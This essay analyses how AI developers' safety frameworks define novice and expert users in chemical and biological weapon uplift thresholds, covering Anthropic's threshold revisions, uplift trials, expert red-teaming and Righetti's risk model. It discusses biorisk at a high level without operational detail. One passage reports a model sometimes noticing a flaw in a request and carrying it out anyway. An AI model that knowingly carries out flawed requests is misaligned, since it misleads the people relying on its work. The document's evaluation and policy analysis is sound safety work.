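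Anthropic explained in 2024 that it wanted to measure risk against the world of 2023 to see how much risk current generations of models were creating. It also conceded that this comparison is hard to make. An evaluator can forbid participants to use chatbots, but can't give them the internet as it was in 2021 or 2023. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and many web pages have appeared since then. A comparison group with today's internet may therefore do better than the policy's baseline, which would make the measured uplift too small.

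In its biosafety brief, the Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether to use a fixed year as the baseline. It supports a fixed year with much the same argument as its warning about risk creep, here called a "shifting goalpost". But it also argues that the wider risk changes over time, and that comparison with an ever more distant past may become too inflexible.

A fixed baseline year also has a practical drawback. Once one model gives novices significant help compared with 2021, every later model of equal ability does too, so the threshold can show that safeguards are still necessary but not whether the newest model has added to the risk. Amazon's wording has the opposite weakness. If "other publicly available research or tools" includes rival AI models, two identical models could be assessed differently because one came out a year later.

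Companies do not always measure against the baseline in their threshold. In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* reported that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.49 on a test of questions about laboratory procedures, compared with 0.34 for the earlier Nova 1.0 Pro and 0.48 for Nova Premier. On another procedural test, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.11 for Nova 1.0 Pro and 0.23 for Nova Premier. These scores show that the new model was about as good as Nova Premier at answering such questions, but they do not measure its uplift over an internet search, which is the baseline in Amazon's threshold.

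A developer could avoid part of this dispute by reporting uplift against both an older baseline and a current one. This would need an extra comparison group, and the older baseline could only be approximate.

### How much help is significant?

The risk thresholds also depend on how much a model helps the novice. Anthropic's threshold requires a model to "significantly help", OpenAI's requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Amazon's requires "material uplift", while Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack. None of these thresholds gives a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use judgement to decide how much help is enough, and that this subjectivity makes their results harder to compare.

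The missing number matters because, without it, a developer could call the same result significant or insignificant without getting any figures wrong. Suppose that 100 novices attempt an attack and that a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Success becomes ten times as likely, which sounds significant, but the expected number of successful attacks rises by only 0.09, from 0.01 to 0.1. That increase might sound small, although a single attack could kill many people.

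Google DeepMind partly avoids the adjective by asking whether the uplift results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. This is closer to what matters, but calculating it requires estimates of how many people would try and how often they would succeed, and nobody has good figures for either. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

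Outside assessors have criticised the lack of numbers more generally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. The assessors calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve. Almost none of the companies set a quantitative limit on the risk they would accept, and without one it is hard to say how much uplift would be too much. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not show that a company has defined its novice badly.

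The developers have a reasonable case for leaving some room for judgement. In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed too often, and it admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities, but considered it sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Meta likewise withholds the steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons. An exact public limit could also encourage a company to build models that score just below it.

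These arguments are good reasons to keep the tests flexible and some of the technical detail secret, but much weaker reasons to leave the user vague. A company does not help an attacker by publishing that its novice has a biology degree, $50,000 and six months. Anthropic's 2024 policy specified the user's schooling, funding and time while leaving the tests open, so a developer can do both. In its present policy, Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of flexibility, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It suggests that third parties should eventually judge whether a developer's argument is adequate, and they would need to know which user the argument is about.

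Developers can partly make up for a vague definition of the novice by being cautious. Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It reported in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards. When a company does this, it matters less whether the engineer counts as a novice, because the safeguards apply either way. The definition matters most when a developer claims that a model is below the threshold and releases it without those safeguards, because the claim may be true for the investor but false for the biology graduate.

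## How do AI developers define the expert or expert team?

Experts can already do much of the work themselves, so a threshold for them has to specify what they still lack. OpenAI and Anthropic both have upper thresholds for novel chemical and biological threats. OpenAI assumes that an expert is using the model, while Anthropic now assumes a well-funded, well-educated team that lacks the expert it needs.

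A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI doesn't specify the expert's qualifications, money or helpers. The expert could be a biologist who finished a doctorate a year ago or one of the world's leading authorities on a disease. The authority might already be able to design the threat, so the model would save time rather than enable the work, whereas the newer biologist might need the model for half the project. Evaluators who recruit different kinds of expert could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High rather than Critical for biology, so it presumably judged that the model could not yet enable an expert to develop such a threat.

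### Three versions of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has described its assumed user in more detail, and has changed the description twice since March 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states with relevant expert teams. Its examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. A model could therefore meet the threshold by substantially speeding up a programme that would eventually have succeeded without it.

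Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the state programme in its threshold with "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", so a private group could now count. The threshold no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and it required the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19's.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known weapons and users with basic technical backgrounds. The current CB-2 wording dates from version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026.

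| Version | Assumed user | What the model must do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Substantially uplift weapons development, for example by speeding it up | Not specified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
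| 3.3, May 2026 | Well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

### The terms of the current wording

In footnotes explaining the current wording, Anthropic describes the well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, as an example of what real malicious actors could plausibly assemble. Everyone on this team would count as an expert under many frameworks, but under CB-2 they count as capable people who lack one decisive kind of knowledge.

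"A small number" of specialists have that knowledge, and Anthropic suggests there are hundreds. The number matters because if thousands of people had the skill, a team with millions of dollars could probably hire one of them, and a model that replaced them would not remove much of a barrier. Anthropic does not specify whether it means hundreds in each speciality or across all the relevant fields. In the first case, the total could be in the thousands.

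To qualify, a model must also enable the team to complete the whole project, from design through testing to deployment, not just replace the specialist at one stage. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The three versions can lead to different verdicts on the same facts. In the invented cases below, a state-backed team has several million dollars and a staff of recent PhDs. The verdicts are interpretations of Anthropic's wording.

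| What the model does for the team | March 2025 | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a missing specialist throughout, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Replaces a missing specialist throughout, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Replaces the specialist in design, but the team must still recruit one for deployment | Crossed | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
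| Cuts the work from four years to one for a team that already has its specialist | Crossed | Probably crossed | Not crossed |

Anthropic and OpenAI would also classify the last case differently. If the model enabled that specialist to design something previously out of reach, it would be Critical under OpenAI's wording but would not meet Anthropic's CB-2, because it would not have replaced anyone.

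### One finding under the older and newer wording

On June 9, 2026, two weeks after the change, Anthropic published a system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the version for general use and has extra safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", but judged that the model did not cross CB-2.

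This finding would very probably have crossed the threshold under the March 2025 wording if the teams included state programmes. Anthropic gave acceleration as one of its examples, and the only real question would have been whether it was substantial.

The February 2026 wording is also close to the finding, since a model that materially increases a team's chances of success would seem to "significantly help" that team. However, that wording also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic did not specify in its finding how destructive the weapons could be, so it is unclear whether the model met that condition.

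Under the current wording, speeding up a team that already has its experts does not count. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was too weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors to replace most forms of world-class expertise. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model near the border.

Anthropic also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The threshold doesn't specify how many areas are enough. A team needs only the expertise its project requires, so a model that can replace experts in only a few fields could still complete a team that lacks a specialist in one of them.

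Despite the verdict, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers (automatic filters) that restrict advanced biology requests, and it planned to offer Mythos 5's biological capabilities only to vetted users. Its plan for a model that crosses CB-2 is similar. It would apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response.

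The larger difference concerns theft. For models that cross CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it does not commit to doing so alone. It kept its existing security for Mythos 5 and conceded that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

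### Anthropic's reason for the change and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change, Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification of what it had always intended. It added that its arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

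That would be true even if the new threshold were much stricter, because a model that can't significantly help a team can't replace its missing specialist either. But a model may be very helpful without replacing anyone, as Mythos 5 appears to be. There is still some support for calling the change a clarification. Under the old wording, Anthropic had cleared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. A leading specialist would supply these abilities, so Anthropic may already have been considering whether a model could replace one.

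The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, rejected the word "clarification". He called the new version "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and a weakening of the policy, because it counts only help that replaces a world-leading specialist. He also objected to the assumption that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concluded that the revision made the threshold harder to meet.

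Mowshowitz and the LessWrong post are right that the model now has to do more to meet the threshold. "Strictly harder" is slightly too strong, because the threshold now also covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, which the February version excluded. It also assumes a richer team, which needs less help from the model.

The new test, whether a team still needs to recruit a particular kind of specialist, is arguably better because it is more definite. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps an expert, so the old wording could eventually have covered every capable model without helping Anthropic identify the most dangerous ones. But teams also fail because they run out of time or money or make too many mistakes, and a model that removed these obstacles would increase the danger without replacing anybody. Anthropic could have kept acceleration as a second way to cross the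 threshold, as it was in March 2025.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models, found in August that they may provide significant uplift to relevant malicious actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz repeated his objection that the definition leaves out other ways of developing novel weapons.

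### How experts test the models

Anthropic bases its CB-2 verdicts largely on two kinds of exercise with people. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate how useful it was. In an *uplift trial*, participants use the model on a set task, ideally with a comparison group that works without it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used both, mostly with an earlier version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. It also ran an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

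| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological scenario | Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user | None described | Moderate to high uplift reported at most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemical scenario | Seven PhD chemists with the model | Three people with only the internet | Mostly moderate uplift |
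| Crop disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Three specialist teams against three generalist teams, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Anthropic calls the participants in the biological and chemical trials "non-expert" because, although they had doctorates, they were not specialists in the threats under study. This fits the CB-2 wording, in which the team consists of recent PhDs and the model has to supply the rarer expertise. "Non-expert uplift" in this system card therefore refers to uplift for people with doctorates, not undergraduates.

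Of the three trials, the chemical trial is the only one for which Anthropic describes a group without the model. It found significant uplift compared with that group, but the group had three people, so one unusually good or bad participant could have changed the result considerably. Anthropic had outside specialists grade the plans. In the biological trial, the teams rated the uplift themselves, and they may have been impressed by help that would not have worked. All five plans had critical gaps, which is a reason to be cautious about those ratings.

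Anthropic regarded the crop exercise as its strongest piece of evidence that the model might cross CB-2. Each two-person team had 16 hours to produce a complete strategy, and independent specialists graded the results on scientific quality and feasibility. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team on both measures, so Anthropic suggested that the model had offset the specialists' greater knowledge.

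With six teams, this is a tentative result. If all six had been equally good and the ranking was pure luck, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

The two groups may therefore have been equal, which would be enough for Anthropic's point, but the result isn't good evidence that the generalists were better. The exercise also had no teams working without the model. Anthropic assumed, without testing it, that the specialists would normally have won, so nobody knows how large an advantage the model cancelled out. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The exercise took two days, which suggests a very large time saving, but this compares a measured time with an estimate.

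The red-teamers' opinions were also mixed. Two biology experts rated Mythos 5 as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist, and several reviewers said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found that it made overconfident plans, preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes noticed a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway. It recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new.

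Anthropic based its verdict on these weaknesses. It also argued that AI models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and that getting the best scientific results from them still takes a lot of expertise in both science and AI. It could not check in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work, so the experts judged written plans.

Automated tests compare models with larger groups of people. In one, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, compared models with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The task was to predict the properties of biological sequences and design better ones. Mythos 5 outperformed 90% of the people at prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best person's result. Anthropic considers such skill necessary for novel weapons work but far from sufficient.

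### How often experts take part, and who can check

Anthropic does not run expert trials for every model. In February 2026, it ran two biology uplift trials and expert red-teaming for Claude Opus 4.6, and also worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on red-teaming. In May, it ran only automated tests for Opus 4.8. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 could not have crossed CB-2 because it was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which had not crossed it.

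This inference is reasonable if one model is weaker in every respect that matters, but *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on parts of two automated tests. The threshold had also just changed. Both facts make an overall comparison less conclusive than a new trial would have been, though they don't show that Opus 4.8 was dangerous.

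Even when Anthropic clears a model, it is often less sure how much the model would help experts than how much it would help others. It expected Opus 4.8 to give limited uplift to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts. It expressed the same uncertainty about Claude Sonnet 5. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

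Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, also went through expert trials, and Anthropic again judged that it did not cross CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees but criticises how Anthropic reached this judgement. The reviewers estimate that some of the human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They consider the evidence too subjective and too slow to gather for more powerful models, and want Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests.

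The reviewers also question the comparison with Dyno's human participants. They estimate that the participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which had a limited computing budget. If so, the test may understate what a well-funded team could achieve with the model.

Their greatest concern is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence for Mythos 5.1, although it gave outside organisations access to the model to assess other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour. They suggest that an outside assessor should at least see all the unpublished data and be able to ask follow-up questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

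An outside laboratory could not repeat the Mythos 5 trials without the version of the model that lacks safety training, the full tasks and the grading criteria, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish any of these. The trials also have no fixed format. The Mythos 5 system card uses a common scale to rate uplift, but the size and make-up of the groups differed between exercises, and some models got no human trials. A change in the reported uplift from one model to the next could therefore come from the model, the participants or the task. A standing panel of experts who tested each major model on comparable tasks, with an outside assessor present, would make it easier to identify the cause without publishing anything dangerous.

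## How does the choice of user change which capabilities count as dangerous?

Which capabilities count as dangerous depends on whether the assessor assumes a novice or an expert. An expert gains almost nothing from a model that explains textbook biology, and original weapon designs are of no use to someone who could never build them. The most useful common measure for comparing the two cases is how much more harm each group could do with the model's help.

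### A simple model of added harm

For any group of assumed users:

added harm per year = attempts per year × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × harm per success

The part in brackets is uplift, measured as a change in the chance of success. The other terms, the number of people who try and the damage a successful attack does, depend mostly on the world outside the model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same parts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack, first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers with it. They object that companies' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk.

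The figures in this table are invented. A successful attack with a known weapon causes one unit of harm, and one with the novel weapon causes a hundred.

| Group and threat | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, known threat | 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| People with basic training, known threat | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.05 |
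| Experts, known threat | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Experts, novel threat | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 100 | 0.15 |

Which group in the table is most worrying depends on whether the assessor compares ratios, percentage points or added harm. Untrained people rank first by ratio because they go from no chance of success to some chance, and people with basic training come next with a sixfold increase. Experts with a known threat gain the most in percentage points, since their success rate rises by three points and every other group's rises by less than half a point. Experts with a novel threat rank first by added harm, and untrained people rank last, although they make 100 of the attempts.

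Readers can therefore learn little about danger from a headline such as "the model makes success six times as likely" unless they know how often the group tries and what it is trying to do. The ranking by added harm is also sensitive to the relative harm of the two weapons. If the novel weapon were less than about 33 times as harmful as the known one, people with basic training would replace the experts at the top.

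### Why the largest gains fall between two limits

People gain little from a model if they cannot act on its advice. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database of AI-predicted structures and could make little sense of the results without more specialised knowledge. A chatbot could have defined the terms, but the journalist judged that turning the definitions into anything useful would have been exhausting.

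People also gain little if they already know what the model would tell them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an assessment by twelve independent experts, who gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success at the technical work and novices 0% to 5%. If those figures are right, even a perfect model could add only 25 to 45 percentage points for the skilled group. It could add 95 to 100 for the novices, but only if it fully made up for their lack of skill.

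Both limits move. The lower limit falls as models improve, because a better model can explain its advice, troubleshoot mistakes and simplify the next step, so people with less training can use it. The upper limit depends on the task as well as the person. Someone who has nothing to learn about a known threat may still be close to a beginner at designing a new one, which is why the experts in the table gain only 1.6 times with the known threat but four times with the novel one.

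### Three kinds of capability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which reported agreement on testing novices, lists tasks that developers should check a model for. These include expert-level scientific reasoning, help with practical work, and research that the model carries out alone. The Forum treats them all as signs that a model may have crossed the threshold for non-experts, but they do not all matter to the same users. The table sorts three broad capabilities by user, and its entries are judgements that follow from the two limits.

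| Capability | Untrained person | Science graduate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining published science | Better understanding, but seldom the ability to act | Fills gaps and saves reading | Little, except outside their own field |
| Troubleshooting practical work | Useful only if they can carry out the correction | Can decide whether the work succeeds | Saves time on familiar work |
| Designing something new | Cannot judge the design or build it | Can rarely build it | Can widen what they are able to attempt |

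Early sceptics of AI risk had explanation in mind when they argued that chatbots only repeat what a search engine finds. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the difference between using a chatbot and searching is still stark, because someone searching alone has to find the scattered pieces and will probably fail. A chatbot's explanation helps people with some training most, since they can recognise when the pieces have been put together well. If an assessor assumes the user is an expert, a model's high score on textbook questions is almost no evidence of danger.

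Help with troubleshooting matters most to users in the middle of the skill range. Written instructions rarely fit a new laboratory exactly, so a person has to notice that something failed, find the cause and adjust. Specialists have learned this through practice that a graduate usually lacks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends uplift studies to test whether a model can help non-experts with such problems, and red-teaming by specialists to test whether it can generate or assess ideas for new threats. An evaluator who picks the wrong participants may miss a capability, because specialists may find troubleshooting advice obvious and beginners can't tell whether an original design would work.

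Design matters mainly to experts at present, partly because it often relies on specialised biological tools whose output few other people can interpret. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer he expects that within a few years AI agents will run such tools for users and explain the results in ordinary language. People with less training would then be able to get designs, though they would still have to build them.

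### Microsoft's ranking of users

Developers have to turn such considerations into levels. Of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, only Microsoft ranked help with a known threat by three levels of skill, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps that scale.

| Risk level | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Some assistance to an expert | Not specified |
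| High | Meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person | Meaningful uplift to an expert |
| Critical | Significantly lower barriers for a low-skilled person | Meaningful uplift to an expert, if the threat is highly dangerous |

Microsoft defines an expert as someone with doctoral-level education in a related field, and a medium-skilled person as someone with, for example, a scientific or technical education. It does not define "low-skilled". Microsoft can release a model rated Medium under its ordinary rules, but a model rated High or Critical needs further review and mitigations before release.

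For known threats, the risk level rises as the user's skill falls, even though, in the invented figures, untrained people add less harm than people with basic training. This is probably because the levels describe how capable the model has become, and being able to help beginners is a sign of a very capable model. A model that can guide a beginner through the work can presumably guide a graduate through it too, so its danger is the sum of the harm added by everyone it helps. In the invented example, that sum is 0.075 for the known threat, of which beginners contribute only 0.01.

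The scale has a gap at the expert end. Medium covers "some assistance" to an expert with a known threat, but neither High nor Critical covers experts with known threats. On a strict reading, a model that greatly improved an expert's chances with a known weapon would remain at Medium and need no extra review. Microsoft might well treat it more severely, because it also weighs factors outside the model and the help available from existing tools. But the omission is safe only if experts rarely try or already succeed without help. In the invented example, experts add more harm with the known threat than untrained people do.

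Microsoft also adjusts its testing to the assumed user. Evaluators have to get the best performance out of a model, for instance by giving it tools or training it further, and their effort should match the resources of the attackers in the scenario. A quick test with simple questions might be realistic for a lone beginner but far too weak for a funded team.

### Numbers against competence

One side of the dispute holds that a model that gives even slight help to large groups of less skilled people does more damage than one that perfects the work of a few specialists. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have both a doctorate in hands-on laboratory biology and enough money to equip a small laboratory. About 20 million people with enough money have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million more have the money but neither degree. If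 one person in a million from each group wanted to cause an epidemic, there would be 0.15 such biologists, 20 STEM graduates and 200 others. Righetti adds that experts may already be able to do the work, which would leave less for AI to contribute.

Others argue for assuming a more skilled user. An expert may be stuck at only one or two points, so a moderately good model is enough to help, while a beginner needs help almost everywhere and can lose months of work to one bad answer. Models are therefore likely to help experts before they can help beginners. If developers wait until complete beginners succeed in a trial, people with partial training may already have been getting dangerous help for some time. A successful expert could also do more damage per attack.

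One of these arguments is about which group adds the most harm once a model can help everybody, while the other is about which group a model helps first. Both could be right, but only for some combinations of how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

### From test results to expected deaths

Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, has made one of the most detailed attempts to supply those figures. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. His model multiplies six estimates:

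1. the number of people with a given education and enough money;
2. the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside it;
4. the chance that such a person would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release causes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

The estimates draw on historical cases, comparisons with other rare crimes, interviews, and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

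Righetti then connects these estimates to test results. He supposes that a randomised trial finds that the share of STEM graduates who can complete a demanding virology task within three months rises from about 1% to 11% when they have an AI model. He also supposes that graduates with the model write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged about half that score. He calls a system that passes both tests an "AI Lab & Ops Coach".

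If a model passed both, and nobody added safeguards, the number of people able to make and release a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death figures are averages, as nobody would die in most years but the toll could reach millions in a very few. Righetti concludes that the result would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework, which defines the term to include the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

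A third test is whether specialists working with a model could produce a virus design that a panel thought likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. If they could, expected deaths would rise further, to about 52,000 a year. The number of capable people would stay the same, but the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic would rise from 20% to 30%, and the resulting deaths would rise fourfold. In the added-harm formula, help with design mostly raises the harm per success, while help with practical work mostly raises the success rate.

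The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with the two coaching abilities runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.6% for that chance and 8,000 for expected deaths. The six specialists alone estimated a smaller effect from AI, with their median rising only from 5,000 deaths to 7,000. All the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures before giving their own, so their agreement with those figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

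### Testing the two arguments

Righetti's main results combine all three groups, but his central estimates also show how much each group contributes. The last two rows of this table are the product of the rows above them and his 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Their totals, 0.16% and 1.14%, differ slightly from his published results because he ran simulations over a range of values.

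| | Biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory, now and with AI | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Could then overcome other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million, now and with AI | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic now | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
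| Yearly chance with AI | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

Biologists with doctorates are by far the smallest group, but they account for about three-quarters of the risk today. STEM graduates account for about two-thirds of the risk that AI adds, and the biologists for only an eighth. An assessor should therefore study the biologists to understand the current risk and the graduates to understand what a model with these abilities would change.

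This supports the argument from numbers, but less than it seems to. Righetti defined the scenario as one in which AI gives STEM graduates a large boost, so the result was almost bound to show that graduates matter. He also assumed the doubling of the biologists' success rate. The figures show what would follow if a model helped graduates that much, but not whether one will.

An earlier, weaker model could have increased the risk from biologists more than the risk from graduates. Suppose, using invented rates, that it raised the biologists' success rate only from 20% to 30% and the graduates' from 1% to 2%, with everything else as it is now. The biologists would then add 0.06 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic and the graduates 0.03. The graduates would add more only when the model became good enough to help large numbers of them complete the whole task.

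A model may have to be very capable to raise novices' success rate, because most would-be attackers give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The specialists he surveyed thought that a STEM graduate's chance of laboratory success without AI would be under 1% after three months and around 7% after a year. Nearly two-thirds of the graduates' expected successes would therefore come from the few who persisted for at least twelve months. To raise the success rate of graduates as a group, a model would have to help people finish the work before they lost interest, which favours the view that novice uplift arrives late.

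However, expert uplift is a less reliable early warning than its supporters suggest. A model can save experts time without changing what they can achieve, and the trials that might distinguish these effects have been small. A warning is also useful only if it can trigger a threshold, and Anthropic's revised threshold for experts no longer counts acceleration alone. Results with experts don't show whether novices are six months or six years behind. Tests with experts and people with partial training are better for noticing a change early, but tests with novices are needed to judge its size, since novices account for the largest increase in Righetti's scenario.

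### Do skill and intent go together?

The simplest version of the argument from numbers assumes that skill and intent are independent, so that a biologist is as likely as anyone else to want to cause mass death. If a population of one million includes 10,000 skilled people and ten people who would attack if they could, independence gives an expected 0.1 skilled attackers. That number falls to 0.01 if skilled people are a tenth as willing as the rest, and rises to 0.9 if they are ten times as willing. The expected number of skilled attackers can therefore vary about ninetyfold while the numbers of skilled people and would-be attackers stay the same.

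According to Transformer, people who want to commit terrorism rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks there remain extremely rare. The deadliest in its modern history, in 2001, killed five people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will change this by giving malicious but otherwise average people the skills they lack.

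Righetti assumes almost the reverse about individuals. In his estimates, biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as STEM graduates. He reasons that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible, and that people are more willing to start something they expect to finish. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a researcher who worked on anthrax. Most of the specialists and superforecasters surveyed also thought biologists were more likely to try, often by a much larger factor, though Righetti found some of their answers unreasonably high.

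At Righetti's rate, 150,000 biologists would make one serious attempt about every 22 years, which is rare enough to fit Transformer's observation even though each biologist is more likely to try than each graduate. The long record of few attacks shows that people rarely have both skill and intent, but there are too few cases to tell whether skill makes intent more or less likely.

Dropping Righetti's assumption changes the estimate of today's risk much more than the estimate of the risk AI would add. If all three groups were equally willing to try, with or without AI, the biologists' share of today's risk would fall from about 74% to 16%. Their share of the added risk would fall from 12% to 2%, and people without doctorates would account for most of it either way. For the biologists to add as much risk as the STEM graduates do, about 1.6 in every million would have to try each year instead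 of 0.3. That is within Righetti's uncertainty range of 0.03 to 3, so his figures make the argument from numbers probable but not certain. Better trials will not settle how many people would try, because they measure skill, but government agencies may hold unpublished records of foiled or abandoned plots that could.

AI may also link skill and intent, because people who hear that it makes an attack feasible might become more willing to try one. The formula for added harm leaves out this effect because it holds the number of attempts constant. In the invented example, if attempts by people with basic training doubled from 20 to 40 when AI raised their success rate, the added harm would be 40 × 0.003 − 20 × 0.0005 = 0.11, more than twice the original 0.05.

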